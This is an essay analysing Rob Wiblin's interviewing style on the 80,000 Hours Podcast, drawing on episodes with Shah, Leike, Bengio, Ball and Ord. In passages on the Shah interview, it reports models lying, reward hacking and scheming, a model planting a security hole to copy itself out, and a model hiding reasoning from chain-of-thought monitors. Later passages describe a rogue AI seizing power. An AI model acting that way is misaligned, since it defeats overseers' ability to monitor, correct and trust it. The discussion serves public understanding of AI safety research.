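# How Rob Wiblin interviews people about AI risk

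## What is the 80,000 Hours Podcast, and why are its interviews so long?

The 80,000 Hours Podcast is an interview show about the world's largest problems and what people can do about them. Since 2025 it has been mostly about artificial intelligence. Rob Wiblin has hosted it since the first episode in June 2017. According to his biography on the 80,000 Hours website, he studied genetics and economics at the Australian National University, worked as a research economist for the Australian government, ran the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford, and joined 80,000 Hours in 2015 as head of research. 80,000 Hours, named for the number of hours in a working life, is a nonprofit that advises people on using their careers to do good. It grew out of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find and do what helps others most.

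Many of Wiblin's guests study, build or regulate advanced AI. They mostly discuss AI risk with him, meaning the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe through loss of control, misuse or a seizure of power. The term AGI (artificial general intelligence) comes up very often, and means AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can do.

Wiblin says the show began out of laziness. He was already interviewing specialists to find out what 80,000 Hours should tell its readers and condensing each conversation into an article, but putting the recordings online was easier. He made the first dozen or so episodes alone before Keiran Harris joined as producer.

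### How an episode is made

Wiblin and Harris give the fullest account of their routine in a behind-the-scenes episode that 80,000 Hours (2022) released that February. Every quarter they met to choose topics and look for gaps in their coverage. Harris thought the choice of guest mattered most, because editing can't rescue an episode with the wrong guest. He advised other podcasters to hold a short test call first.

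Wiblin prepared by reading the guest's book, or otherwise learning the guest's general view of the world, before writing questions. If an author was promoting a new book on other podcasts, he preferred to wait, listen to those interviews and then respond to them. He said he had made the beginner's mistake of writing down the questions he most wanted answered, such as how to weigh the interests of different animal species, when the guest had no way of answering them. He learned to start from what the guest was likely to know. Harris said they often finished with five to ten pages of unused questions.

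Guests could read the questions beforehand and strike out any they disliked. Afterwards they received a transcript and could cut anything or re-record passages. Wiblin said in the 80,000 Hours recording that people don't have to watch every word while they talk if they know they can remove a remark later. Harris also asked guests to pause every couple of minutes so that Wiblin could come in, since academics in particular tend to lecture. Her main complaint about Wiblin was his habit of asking two questions at once, which more or less guarantees a long answer.

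During editing, Ben Cordell, the audio engineer, took out filler words and false starts. Harris cut unproductive questions and moved sections around so that the most engaging part came first, even if it had happened three hours into the recording. With inexperienced guests, ten or more hours of tape could become a two-hour episode. Other conversations were published almost unedited. Neither the running time of a published episode nor the order of its questions is therefore a reliable guide to how Wiblin conducted the interview.

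That was a team of four, and the division of labour has since been changing. 80,000 Hours' *Open positions to grow our podcast team* (2025) said that the hosts were still doing much of the work around each episode, including finding guests and shaping the argument. The organisation wanted to hire someone who could draft questions and anticipate cruxes, the points in a disagreement where changing your mind would change your conclusion. A job advertisement is only evidence of a plan. By November 2026 the episode credits listed two producers and a group of video editors, but no researcher, so it is unclear how many of the questions Wiblin now writes himself.

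Each interview also comes with a lot of text. Katy Moore has prepared transcripts with links to the works that guests mention, and the episode notes divide the recording into timed chapters. Wiblin's 2025 interview with Holden Karnofsky, who works at the AI company Anthropic, has 36 chapters. More recently, the team has started adding a written "interview in a nutshell" to some transcripts, which readers can use to get the main points quickly or decide whether to spend an afternoon on the full interview.

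### What the length allows, and what it costs

In June 2026, the podcast directory Play Podcasts listed 338 episodes of the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, with a median length of 2 hours 20 minutes. Most ran between 1 hour 36 minutes and 2 hours 51 minutes. These figures cover the whole feed, including other hosts' interviews and short essays, so they don't measure Wiblin's interviews alone.

Wiblin's own interviews have been this long for years. In 2018 he recorded a session with Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI. After Harris listened to it and said it was his favourite so far, Wiblin and Christiano recorded another 90 minutes. Wiblin's interview with Richard Moulange, a specialist in how AI affects biological weapons, came out on 31 March 2026 and lasts 3 hours 7 minutes. The Karnofsky interview took two days to record and lasts more than 4 hours 20 minutes.

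Wiblin makes an economist's argument for interviewing fewer people at greater length. Reading the book, booking the time and setting up the microphones take about the same effort whether the guest talks for twenty minutes or four hours. Harris adds that guests who have told their story many times run out of their practised sixty-minute routine and have to say something new in the third hour. Wiblin thinks the best material often comes about then, once he and the guest have answered each other and reached considerations that they would never reach in a shorter interview. Because philanthropy pays for the show, he can also use the last half hour to discuss what a listener might do, even if few people want to hear it.

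The Moulange episode shows how Wiblin uses the extra time. He first asks whether the danger from bioterrorists is overstated, and later argues that the situation is hopeless. He and his guest then discuss five possible defences for ten to fifteen minutes each: limiting access to AI tools, training models to refuse, surveillance, universal vaccines and the screening of DNA orders. In a one-hour interview, those discussions would have taken up all the time, leaving none for the question of how serious the threat is.

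Wiblin named some of the drawbacks of long interviews in the 2022 80,000 Hours episode. With no time limit, there is less pressure to ask the best question, and people can go on too long. Listeners had written in to ask for half-hour episodes instead of four-hour ones. He suggested, without much sympathy, that they might prefer the key points on the website.

The same complaint came up again in November 2025, in the comments on *Changes to the 80k podcast* (Hutchinson, 2025). Michelle Hutchinson had taken over strategy for the podcast so that Wiblin could concentrate on hosting. One listener wrote that it was hard to find two to four hours of full attention, so they had drifted off during some episodes and never started others. They wanted pieces of 30 minutes to an hour. Another commenter had been playing older episodes in chunks of 30 to 45 minutes over several days, and had found the episodes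 "indescribably useful". Hutchinson answered that length was one of the things the team wanted to experiment with. A handful of comments isn't enough to tell how many people give up partway, but the difficulty is real for some of those who like the show enough to write about it.

### Praise and influence

The best-known compliment to Wiblin is from the economist Tyler Cowen, himself a prolific interviewer, who called him "one of the interviewers I most respect, and indeed, envy". 80,000 Hours prints it on the podcast's page, next to a listener's remark that the show substantially changed how he thinks about the entire world. A writer at the economics blog EconLog put Wiblin's interviews among the most in-depth and best prepared "in the world of ideas". That writer had just been a guest on the show, and Cowen has been one too. Their praise is informative about Wiblin's preparation because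 they saw it for themselves, but guests are hardly neutral, and 80,000 Hours chooses which quotations to put on its website.

I would be wrong to leave out the disappointed listeners, whose praise is in some ways worth more.

Matt Lerner told Hutchinson that he now listens much less. He also said that he had little hope of finding episodes like the older ones elsewhere, and that the questions on comparable shows are worse. Another critic said that ideas from four past interviews, on subjects from vaccine markets to American foreign policy, had become part of how she thinks. The show has more than one host, so Wiblin doesn't deserve all the credit for what they praised.

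In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has since become Coefficient Giving and is 80,000 Hours' largest funder, surveyed people about what had led them to take an interest in work on global catastrophic risks. Among respondents who said that 80,000 Hours had significantly influenced them, 45% cited the podcast as an important part of that influence. Respondents could name several programmes, and the podcast came out highest of any that 80,000 Hours runs. Hutchinson doesn't give the size of this group. The podcast therefore mattered a good deal among people who cared about these risks and whom 80,000 Hours had already reached, but the survey didn't measure how often it changes an ordinary listener's mind.

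Hutchinson put the podcast's audience at about 127,000 subscribers across Spotify, YouTube and Apple Podcasts in November 2025. 80,000 Hours reported that listenership that year was around 60% higher than in the same period of 2024. It also said it regularly heard from staff in government and at leading AI companies who found the episodes useful.

### From many causes to one

In 2022 Wiblin said people might be surprised how little the show had covered AI. Harris thought their quarterly planning would keep them from discovering one day that 80% of the past year's episodes had been about it, which he called the kind of mistake he hoped to avoid. By the team's count, about 12 of the 38 main-feed episodes in 2024 were about AI. In 2025 the team decided that this was too few for a problem it considered so urgent, and set a target of around 80%.

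In *Expression of Interest*, a spring 2025 advertisement for a new host, the 80,000 Hours team proposed changing the show's format along with its subject. Instead of occasional in-depth interviews, it would release several pieces a week, including "voice essays", in which a host reads a prepared argument. The team argued that mainstream coverage of AGI was absent or superficial, and that a show which earned people's trust early would have influence once everyone else caught up. Zershaaneh Qureshi, later introducing herself as a new host, told listeners that the show had fully embraced video. Tom Reed has since joined her, Wiblin and Luisa Rodriguez as a host.

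By 2026 the podcast feed mixed short commentaries with long interviews. In February Wiblin released a 25-minute essay on why forecasts of AGI had swung back and forth during 2025, and a week later an interview of 2 hours 54 minutes with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra. In April he released a 20-minute episode in which he argued against three criticisms of Anthropic and then discussed leaked documents from Meta.

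The essays were even more prominent in November. On the 24th, the eight newest items in 80,000 Hours' feed on Apple Podcasts had been published since the 5th, and none was a newly recorded interview by Wiblin. He presented an essay on what the new Congress could do about AI, introduced a set of lectures by Christiano, and re-released the Karnofsky interview from the year before. The only new interview was Reed's, with the China specialist Julian Gewirtz. The other four items were two essays by Rodriguez, a guide to older episodes and a conversation taken from another podcast.

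Those twenty days are too few to represent the whole autumn, and they came just after a congressional election, to which a short essay is a natural response. They don't show that Wiblin has given up long interviews, but because of them we can't safely call the three-hour interview his usual format at the end of 2026. He became known for interviews of that length and was still publishing new ones that spring.

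### The complaint about repetition

Some longtime listeners objected more to the subject than to the length. Lerner's reply to Hutchinson received more votes than the announcement it responded to. He considers AI critically important, but he thinks about it all day at work and doesn't much enjoy hearing about it afterwards. He was also sharing episodes much less with people outside effective altruism, many of whom would once have tried a three-hour episode on vaccines and perhaps become interested in AI later. Another listener had recommended the show to dozens of people before the change and to nobody since. A third, who works in AI and is interested in safety, found the AI episodes repetitive. Others suggested new subtopics, or guests more sceptical of the show's assumptions.

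Wiblin replied on 19 November 2025 that he had independently begun to worry that the show had become too narrow and repetitive that year. But he warned the forum's readers not to expect it to become as interesting to them as it once was, because it now had a different purpose. He added that the best strategy might even make the show less interesting in general. For example, he considers the AI Policy Podcast much duller than his own show used to be, but very influential. He thought the best strategy depended on whether a podcast aims to win over people who aren't yet persuaded or to equip people who are.

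He also pointed to YouTube, where people behave very differently from listeners on audio apps. An interview that covers familiar ground may bore a regular subscriber but still persuade a stranger who finds it through YouTube's recommendations. Hutchinson had reported that most of the past year's growth came from YouTube, which gives the argument some support. But it conflicts somewhat with the original case for long interviews. In 2022 Harris had called it essential to offer material that people couldn't get elsewhere, and the third hour was valuable because by then the guest had run out of familiar things to say. A newcomer on YouTube may get more from a good first hour.

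Wiblin didn't press the point very far. He concluded that the show had moved too far from what people had liked about it, and that he needed more unexpected guests and points of view, and a wider range of topics.

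## Which questions does he keep asking about AI risk?

Wiblin asks very different guests much the same questions. He asks how likely an outcome is, what evidence has changed the guest's mind or would change it, how the guest answers people who disagree, and what listeners should do with their careers. This summary draws on a close reading of a few episodes he hosted that show these questions well. A count of every episode might give a different picture of how often he asks each one.

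All four come up in his interview with Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Wiblin recorded it on 4 December 2025. Play Podcasts lists its release date as 2 June 2026 and its length as 2 hours 48 minutes.

### Ten minutes with Rohin Shah

Misalignment means an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Many people in AI safety expect it to end in catastrophe without an enormous effort to prevent it. Shah has worked on the problem since 2017 and thinks the ordinary methods companies already use will probably be enough. In the 80,000 Hours transcript, Wiblin sets out this view and asks, "Why do you think our chances are so good?"

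Shah replies that he has seen no compelling argument that catastrophic misalignment happens by default. He thinks the existing arguments show that it is plausible, which is enough to justify working on it, but that they have large holes as arguments that it is likely.

Wiblin objects by naming people who have tried to show exactly that. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the subject, argues (in Wiblin's very rough summary) that what a model learns in training will carry over badly to new situations. Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith fear that people will accidentally teach models to deceive us by giving them inaccurate feedback. Wiblin adds that models already lie and "reward hack", meaning they find ways to score well without doing what the task was for.

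Shah agrees that companies could easily train a model to be deceptive by accident, and says it may even be likely. But he asks how long the training tasks last. Companies might use reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good results) on tasks lasting a week or at most a month, but they won't use it on tasks lasting a year. He would therefore expect a model that cheats to get a high score by the end of the week. A model would need a much longer-term, ambitious goal to try to take over the world. Shah can't rule out that habits learned on short tasks might grow into such goals, but he doesn't think we should expect it. Some existing examples of scheming look to him like a model playing the incompetent villain of a science fiction novel.

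Wiblin then asks how much of Shah's confidence comes from today's models being so helpful and easy to steer, which Wiblin thinks is most optimists' main reason. Shah says not much of it does, because his original worry was about supervising systems whose reasoning humans can't follow. Current models aren't capable enough to pose that problem, so success with them is weak evidence. The question was useful because many listeners would have assumed that his confidence came largely from current models. Shah is optimistic because he finds the case for catastrophe weak and expects many of the problems to become apparent early enough for people to work on them.

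The central question is whether training on short tasks produces long-term goals. Wiblin never puts it in those words, and he moves on about ten minutes into the episode. He says that with many guests they could fill the whole conversation this way, but "every episode would start to sound the same". Two weeks earlier, he had written that he worried the show was becoming repetitive.

That was a pity, because he had a good follow-up in his own archive. *AGI disagreements and misconceptions* (Wiblin and Rodriguez, 2025) includes a clip from his 2023 interview with Cotra, in which she says that an AI takeover doesn't depend on a system having one simple, long-term goal. A system with messy and inconsistent drives might still not want humans in charge. If she's right, Shah's point about the length of training tasks matters less than he thinks. Cotra was arguing only that takeover is plausible,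 which Shah accepts, so the two may not disagree much. Listeners would have learned more from Shah's answer to this argument than from hearing that he disagrees with her in general.

### How likely is it?

Wiblin never asks Shah for a probability of catastrophic misalignment. Shah says things will "probably" be fine, and a listener can't tell whether he means 60% or 98%.

Wiblin did ask Jan Leike for a numerical estimate of AI risk in 2023, when Leike was head of alignment at OpenAI and about to co-lead its Superalignment project. The project had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In the 80,000 Hours transcript, Wiblin asks, "Would you venture to say what your p(doom) is," and explains the term as the probability of "a very bad outcome from AI". He also asks whether Leike's estimate has gone up or down over the past year.

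Leike doesn't find the question useful. He says his answer would depend more on his mood than on anything in the world, and that a careful estimate would have to cover a huge range of possible futures. Wiblin then guesses between 10% and 90%. On that estimate, the danger is large enough to be worth a lot of work, but not so large that the work is hopeless. Wiblin doubts that a more exact figure would change what he does from day to day. Leike says he would probably give the same range.

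Wiblin doesn't ask how Leike arrived at his range, and he doesn't return to whether it has changed. Leike gave it only after hearing Wiblin's, so we shouldn't count the two as independent estimates. We do learn that neither man was close to certain in either direction, and that Leike could be very hopeful about his project while accepting at least a 10% chance of disaster, which is worth knowing about the person in charge of it. But no later event could show that Leike's range was wrong.

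Part of the trouble is that "a very bad outcome" could mean human extinction, a permanent dictatorship or something milder. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told Wiblin in 2026 that he now thinks catastrophe is probably more likely to come from people using AI to seize power than from AI escaping human control. Someone who counts dictatorship as a very bad outcome could give a much higher probability than someone who doesn't, even if they agree about what will happen.

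The period an estimate covers matters just as much, and neither Wiblin nor Leike mentioned a date. If the risk of catastrophe were a steady 2% a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 18% over ten years and 64% over fifty. Two guests could quote those figures and still hold the same view of the danger.

A guest's estimate also depends on what they assume people will do, so one that includes everyone's best efforts isn't comparable with one based on nobody trying. Shah is optimistic on the assumption that companies will continue their safety work, and Leike said that the outcome was still up to us.

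Some numbers on the show sound like estimates of risk but aren't. In the excerpts Wiblin published, Bengio says that "even a 1% chance" of disaster is unacceptable to him. He is describing how much risk he would tolerate, but anyone who reads only the quotation at the top of the episode's page could easily think he puts the risk at 1%.

The clearest forecast in the Shah interview is about chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Many people worry that this will stop working within a year or two, and Wiblin asks why Shah expects it to last longer. Shah gives a median of four or five years, though Wiblin didn't ask for a forecast. His reason is that current models can do only a limited amount of thinking in a row without writing something down. They learn to reason in human language during their first stage of training, and later training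 is too inefficient to replace that language with a new one.

Wiblin tests this by asking whether a model could hide a second line of thought among unlikely words if a company let it pass along a spread of possible words at each step, instead of choosing one. Shah suggests throwing away all but the top few words and checking whether the model still performs as well. Wiblin adds that you could also check whether it still makes the same recommendation. By the end, a listener has a rough date, a mechanism and a way to check for problems, and can judge the forecast without trusting Shah. The date needs adjusting because Shah was counting from December 2025 and the public heard him six months later.

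### What would change your mind?

Wiblin asks what has changed a guest's mind, or failed to, more often than he asks what would change it. He tells Shah that every couple of years there is "kind of a freakout" in which people suddenly expect AI to start improving itself very soon, and that Shah never seems to join in. He then asks, "Why haven't you updated based on events that have occurred?"

Shah thinks the biggest of these panics came from OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3, which relied on reinforcement learning. Since at least 2019, he had expected companies to use that method. If anything, the models should have made him expect AGI slightly later, because their new skills didn't spread as widely to other kinds of work as they might have. Wiblin asks whether wider spread is "the thing that would cause you to have a timelines freakout". Shah agrees, saying he would expect AGI sooner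 if training a model on one kind of practical task made it good at quite different ones.

This is a better result than Wiblin got on misalignment, since it gives listeners something to watch for. He got it by offering the answer himself and asking whether he had it right, which he does constantly. The habit helps people who got lost during a long technical explanation, but it also makes it easy for a guest to agree to a simpler view than the one they hold. Shah did correct him at least once, gently pointing out that technical listeners might want to swap the words "wide" and "deep" in his summary of how models compute.

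Shah also volunteers some evidence that would change his mind about misalignment. He says it would be a very big deal for him if an audit caught a model planting a security hole so that it could copy itself out of the company. He brings this up well over an hour after the two had dropped the subject.

Wiblin asks Leike which developments of the past ten years have made him so hopeful. Leike points out that language models understand a lot about what people want, and that training them on human preferences has worked far better than he expected. Wiblin replies that a sceptic would accept all that and still worry, because a model can know what you want without caring about it. "Have we seen any evidence for this second thing," he asks. Leike says that getting models to care is the problem his team is trying to solve, but he offers no evidence of progress on it.

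Wiblin had two changes of mind to ask Bengio about. Bengio runs the research at LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build what he calls Scientist AI. Its developers would train it to estimate what is true, whereas today's models learn to predict what a person would say. Wiblin asks why Bengio has become so much more optimistic about the idea in the past six months. Bengio credits about eight months of mathematical work on the conditions under which such a system would be honest.

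Bengio's older change of mind is more personal. In *The New York Times* in 2019, he had dismissed fears about losing control of AI. Wiblin misquotes him, Bengio objects, and they agree that he had used the word "ridiculous", possibly only about the scenario in the *Terminator* films. Bengio says he had believed the danger was very far off and had wanted to feel good about his work. He says love for his children made him face the problem after ChatGPT came out.

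Wiblin asks Bengio, "Do you really think that was the reason for you?" He adds that people on the other side explain away his own worries the same way, by telling him he has read too much science fiction, and that he finds this frustrating and unpersuasive. Bengio agrees that they have to answer opposing arguments one by one. Wiblin deserves credit for rejecting the easy explanation that people who disagree with him and Bengio are protecting their feelings. But a listener who wants to learn which argument changed Bengio's mind hears mostly about his emotions.

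### What do you say to people who disagree?

Wiblin often presents objections to a guest as somebody else's, which lets him press the guest without arguing the case as his own. In his compilation with Rodriguez, he explains that he tries not to make interviews all about his own opinions. By 2023, so many of those opinions had built up that she interviewed him instead.

Asking a guest to respond to a critic works best when Wiblin knows the critic's argument in detail. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI safety and has been on the show, had criticised the safety report that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 3 Pro model. Wiblin puts three of Mowshowitz's complaints to Shah.

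Mowshowitz thought the company had been too relaxed about the model passing a cybersecurity test by using a shortcut. Shah says the company counted this as a success for the model, and so as a sign of danger, in a score of 11 out of 12. Mowshowitz also complained that the persuasion results left out absolute levels, so nobody could tell how persuasive the model was. Shah can't say much about that because another team did the work, but he is confident they weren't hiding anything. The last complaint was that the standard for a dangerous model seems to rise whenever the models improve. Shah says the tests have become more rigorous as people learn what to look for, and admits this is hard to distinguish from moving the goalposts.

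Wiblin also presses Shah on another cybersecurity test Shah had mentioned, which was important in judging the model safe but too unfinished to describe in the report. He asks whether this would seem "awfully convenient" to a cynic. When Shah says that full details belong in research papers, Wiblin tells him that "people don't read papers, Rohin". Eventually Wiblin identifies what Shah and Mowshowitz disagree about. Shah thinks the reports exist to record a formal decision that a model is safe, while Mowshowitz wants them to force a company to reveal danger even when it would prefer not to. Shah would give that job to outside auditors with access to the company.

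Wiblin's questions about a famous or learned critic are much less useful when he hasn't read the critic's argument. One listener asks Leike whether OpenAI has seen Roman Yampolskiy's case that alignment is impossible. Wiblin admits he doesn't know exactly what the arguments are. Leike says he looked at the paper and wasn't persuaded, because such proofs depend on assumptions that may be false, but neither he nor Wiblin names one. Wiblin then sympathises with Leike's exasperation at people who say the problem can't be solved. Listeners can't tell from this exchange whether Yampolskiy has a point.

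Wiblin shares Bengio's fears, but he says he is "a little bit sceptical" that Scientist AI would be more capable than ordinary models, because if it were, the companies would be spending more money on it. Bengio answers that the companies don't yet understand the idea, partly because he hasn't published the mathematics, and that fierce competition keeps them focused on small improvements to what they already have. Wiblin suggests that a company that is losing might have more reason to gamble on a new method. Bengio calls this plausible, but neither of them can name a company likely to do this.

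In the full 80,000 Hours transcript, Wiblin also raises the criticism that Bengio's harmless predictor would be too easy to turn into an agent, because someone could keep asking it which action would best achieve their goal and then take that action. Bengio accepts this and says he now intends to build an agent in much that way, while keeping the safety guarantees. The system would estimate how reliable its answers were and reject questions it couldn't answer reliably.

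Bengio is less convincing on whether any of this can be ready in time. Wiblin says they are in a race and don't have long. Bengio replies that with stakes this high it would be irrational not to try. That may well be true, and it's a reason to fund the project, but a listener still doesn't know whether it will arrive before the systems it is meant to replace.

Wiblin sometimes asks guests about apparent contradictions in their own answers. In a clip in 80,000 Hours' *2025 Highlight-o-thon*, he asks the AI policy specialist Helen Toner whether the United States is on track to stop China from stealing its best models. She says no, and that the best hope is that China will think freely available models are nearly as good and won't bother. "But isn't there a bit of a contradiction," Wiblin asks, if America is racing to get there first and the result is hardly worth stealing? Toner answers that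 it may not be a race. A race has a finish line, which here would mean that the first AI able to improve itself gives its owner a lead nobody could close. If AI instead gets steadily better and spreads through the economy, the two countries will compete without either ever winning outright. It takes Wiblin three questions to bring out the assumption of a finish line. Toner considers that assumption risky because it makes some decisions look obviously right when that isn't clear at all.

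The February 2025 compilation handles disagreement differently, by putting Tom Davidson, who believes AI could cause explosive economic growth, directly before the economist Michael Webb, who is sceptical. Each gets about seven minutes. Because the clips come from separate interviews, neither can reply to the other, and listeners have to work out for themselves where the two disagree.

Wiblin gets further with Shah on the same subject. Shah says that ideas become harder to find over time, while better tools make research faster, and these effects have roughly cancelled out to give growth of about 3% a year. Growth should stay fairly steady if AI is only another tool, but if AI systems become researchers in their own right, a company can copy them by the million, and growth might go from 3% one year to 10% the next and then 50%. Wiblin repeats this in plainer words and asks how anyone could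 tell when AI has stopped being a tool.

Shah would measure whether AI progress is accelerating. He had worked with the research group Epoch AI on a method for combining many tests of AI ability into a single score, and when he plotted that score against time, it had followed a straight line since 2020. He would look for the line to bend upwards. Wiblin objects that companies train their models to do well on tests, and that a small rise in a score might have a large effect on the economy. Shah accepts both points but thinks a real acceleration would still be obvious.

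### What should listeners do?

Wiblin's questions near the end of an interview clearly reflect 80,000 Hours' interest in careers. He tells Leike he dreams that their conversation will "help get you lots of great applications". They then spend about twenty minutes on jobs, with Wiblin asking how many people Leike is hiring, what background they need, how good they have to be, whether they can work remotely and whether OpenAI sponsors visas. Leike expects to hire at least ten people by the end of the year, doesn't require a doctorate, and tells anyone in doubt to apply.

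These are useful facts that few other interviewers would bother to collect. Leike was also the best person to ask, though as an employer he had an incentive to make the jobs sound attractive. Wiblin raises the main moral objection, that joining OpenAI might speed up the technology people fear. Leike won't promise that his team's work would have no such effect. He argues that one more person adds little to the many already making AI more powerful, but a lot to the few working on safety. Wiblin mentions an 80,000 Hours article that collected a range of views on the question, but says that in this case Leike's reasoning seems pretty clear to him. After the interview, he invites listeners to apply for 80,000 Hours' free advice and says its advisers have begun recommending people directly to employers.

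Wiblin gives Shah about six minutes on hiring. "What sort of roles are you finding hardest to fill?" he asks. Shah wants people who will do the obvious thing and get it working inside a complicated product, so software engineering skill now matters more than it did a year or two ago. His team is hiring less than Anthropic or OpenAI. Wiblin asks for a pitch, and Shah says company safety teams are probably the biggest influence on whether AI systems are technically safe. Wiblin accepts this and moves to his closing question.

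He didn't ask for the case against applying, so anyone weighing the pitch has to remember a drawback that came up two hours earlier. He had asked Shah the audience's most common question, which was whether the safety team could veto a dangerous model. It can't, because its role is advisory and Google's chief executive can overrule its recommendations.

Wiblin asks how researchers outside the companies can get their work used. Shah advises them to talk to someone at the company before they start, to bring a solution or a way of measuring a problem, and to try the simplest method first. Shah also mentions, unprompted, what he would do if he had to change careers. One option is to grade the companies on safety, which one researcher was doing roughly half-time at a project called AI Lab Watch. The other is to help governments and regulators use AI so they can keep up with it. Neither job is at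 an AI company, and Wiblin follows up on both.

Wiblin asks Bengio what people who already work at the companies should stop doing. Bengio begs them not to let AI systems they can't trust design the next generation. The notes Wiblin published with the episode are aimed at people still looking for work, and link to vacancies at LawZero and at Coefficient Giving, which funds 80,000 Hours.

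## Does he give sceptics of AI risk a fair hearing?

People have different reasons for not sharing the show's worries about AI. Some doubt that AGI is near, and others doubt that it would be dangerous. Still others accept that powerful AI is coming and could do serious harm, but think governments would make things worse by regulating it now.

Wiblin has interviewed Toby Ord of Oxford University, who thinks AGI could easily be more than a decade away, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who opposes most regulation of AI for now. The best-known doubts on the show about the danger itself came from Ben Garfinkel in 2020, but Howie Lempel conducted that interview, so it isn't evidence of Wiblin's style. Among Wiblin's own guests, Rohin Shah comes close to doubting the danger, since he thinks catastrophe is unlikely, though he works to prevent it. Other guests have doubted a single step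 in the argument for AI risk. For example, a compilation by Wiblin and Rodriguez includes Hugo Mercier arguing that even superhuman AGI wouldn't be very persuasive.

Wiblin also states sceptical views himself, in their strongest form, before he answers them. This differs from inviting a sceptic, who could object to his summary.

### Dean Ball and the case for waiting

In *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal* (December 2025), Wiblin talks for about three hours with Ball, who spent five months in the White House as the main staff writer of the American AI Action Plan. Ball puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80% or 90%. He had opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the most capable AI models, but supported its milder successor, SB 53. He changed his mind partly because he tried OpenAI's first reasoning model and saw how quickly AI was about to improve.

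In the 80,000 Hours transcript, Wiblin says that he, like most people in AI safety, wants rules in place a couple of years early. He says that governments that wait may miss the deadline, and that early rules give everyone time to learn from mistakes. He also gives the arguments against early rules, which are that nobody can solve a problem without knowing what it looks like, and that governments tend to pass rules and then leave them alone.

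Ball doesn't correct this account of his position, and he adds an example. Companies might get models to learn on the job by letting them read far more text at once, or they might build models that permanently change themselves as they work. Ball thinks self-changing models would need quite different rules, and he doesn't want to write laws on the assumption that either method will win.

This is a good reason to think early rules might be the wrong ones, but it leaves open how a government that waits would act in time. Ball says democratic governments are meant to react to events, except when a threat is well understood, such as quantum computers breaking today's encryption. Wiblin doesn't return to the deadline.

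He is more persistent about Ball's claim that guesses about the future can guide his own decisions but shouldn't guide his policy advice. Wiblin compares this to a doctor who recommends extra tests that they wouldn't bother to have themselves, and asks whether the patient wouldn't rather know what the doctor really thinks. Ball says he distrusts his own intuitions. Wiblin asks whether he is worried about being wrong or about imposing his views on people, and Ball says both. Wiblin then asks why he trusts those intuitions in his private life. Ball answers that he will bet on financial markets because prices are easier to predict, but that being 60% or 70% confident isn't enough when a policy affects so many people. Whether or not you agree with him, this answers the objection, and it took Wiblin three follow-up questions to draw it out.

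Wiblin even reminds Ball of an argument that helps Ball's own case. When Ball sounds fairly relaxed about overregulation, Wiblin says he had expected more pessimism and recalls Ball's blog post about SB 1047. In it, Ball had warned that once AI threatened teachers' jobs, their unions would try to take over any office the state had created to deal with catastrophic risks. Ball says he still believes this. He then proposes that AI companies have private supervisors, which the government would charter and occasionally audit.

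At one point Wiblin and Ball almost swap sides. Wiblin suggests that the threat of a ruinous lawsuit should make companies at least somewhat careful about helping someone start a pandemic. Ball is less sure, because a company that would go bankrupt either way has little reason to spend more on prevention. He calls this the canonical argument for regulation.

Wiblin does less well on rogue AI, although he says people's views on it are probably the best predictor of what they think about AI policy. Ball argues that businesses have been more successful conquerors than countries in modern times, so an AI that wanted power would try to create economic value. Wiblin doesn't ask why such an AI would still need people once it was rich, or which technical trends Ball finds reassuring. Instead, he describes another scenario, in which countries hand military decisions to AI to keep up with rivals, and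 the AI can then stage a coup without an uprising. Ball says the American military is struggling to use AI at all, and that no democratic leader would have reason to hand over control. Wiblin points out that a leader who wanted to seize power might. Ball partly agrees and moves on to how small a future government could be.

About an hour later Wiblin tries a different approach and asks which policies would make sense if you were worried. Ball thinks Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that disaster is nearly certain would lead to a global pause. He says even a weaker version would mean tracking computer chips as if they were uranium. Wiblin replies that his own estimate of the risk is around 10%, and that at 10% you still care about the downsides of preventing it. He suggests research into how models work internally, transparency rules for companies, and AI systems that monitor other AI systems.

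Ball thinks all of these would be useful, but worries that one malicious person with a rogue AI could destroy the world. Wiblin suggests that well-behaved models with more computing power might fight it off. He then raises the main problem with his own idea, that the rogue AI could release a pandemic. By the end, Ball says Wiblin is describing something much closer to the world Ball himself imagines. People could misuse AI even if it never went rogue, so someone needs to be able to see what the leading companies are doing about both dangers.

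This is a sensible way to find policies that people with different fears can support, but it doesn't resolve the original disagreement. Ball had said that somebody would probably have to create a rogue AI on purpose. Wiblin never asks him to defend this claim, though if it's true, much of the misalignment research that Wiblin's guests do is far less urgent than they think.

### Toby Ord and the timing of AGI

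Wiblin treats Ord more as someone whose work he relies on than as an opponent. Their June 2025 episode was about the limits of scaling (improving AI by using more computing power). According to 80,000 Hours, Ord told him there was "some snake oil" in the industry, but that this could still be a transformative moment in history.

Ord's analysis then became a large part of Wiblin's own case for expecting slower progress. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Wiblin (2026) told listeners that more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models seemed to come from giving them longer to think. This is expensive because the company pays for the extra thinking every time somebody asks a question. Wiblin added that he wasn't very confident in this argument, because AI companies had run out of easy gains before and had always found something else to scale up.

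Wiblin interviewed Ord again on 2 July 2026, for 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*. He starts by asking whether self-improving AI will cause an explosion in AI capabilities. Ord says no. Wiblin says, "Go on," and Ord explains that AI research also takes strategic decisions and new ideas, so even instant programming might not bring AGI much closer. Wiblin asks what would happen if AI could do everything the researchers do, and whether that is the crux. Ord says an explosion would then be quite plausible, although progress might already be levelling off by then. Within a few minutes, listeners know what they would have to believe to disagree with Ord.

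Ord isn't much of a test of how Wiblin treats people who reject his worries, because Ord shares most of them. He wants a moratorium on superintelligence and describes four ways self-improving AI would be dangerous. His median date for transformative AI is 2038, but he can't rule out its arrival within nine months. By transformative AI, he means AI that is capable of taking over the world and at least doubles the speed of scientific progress.

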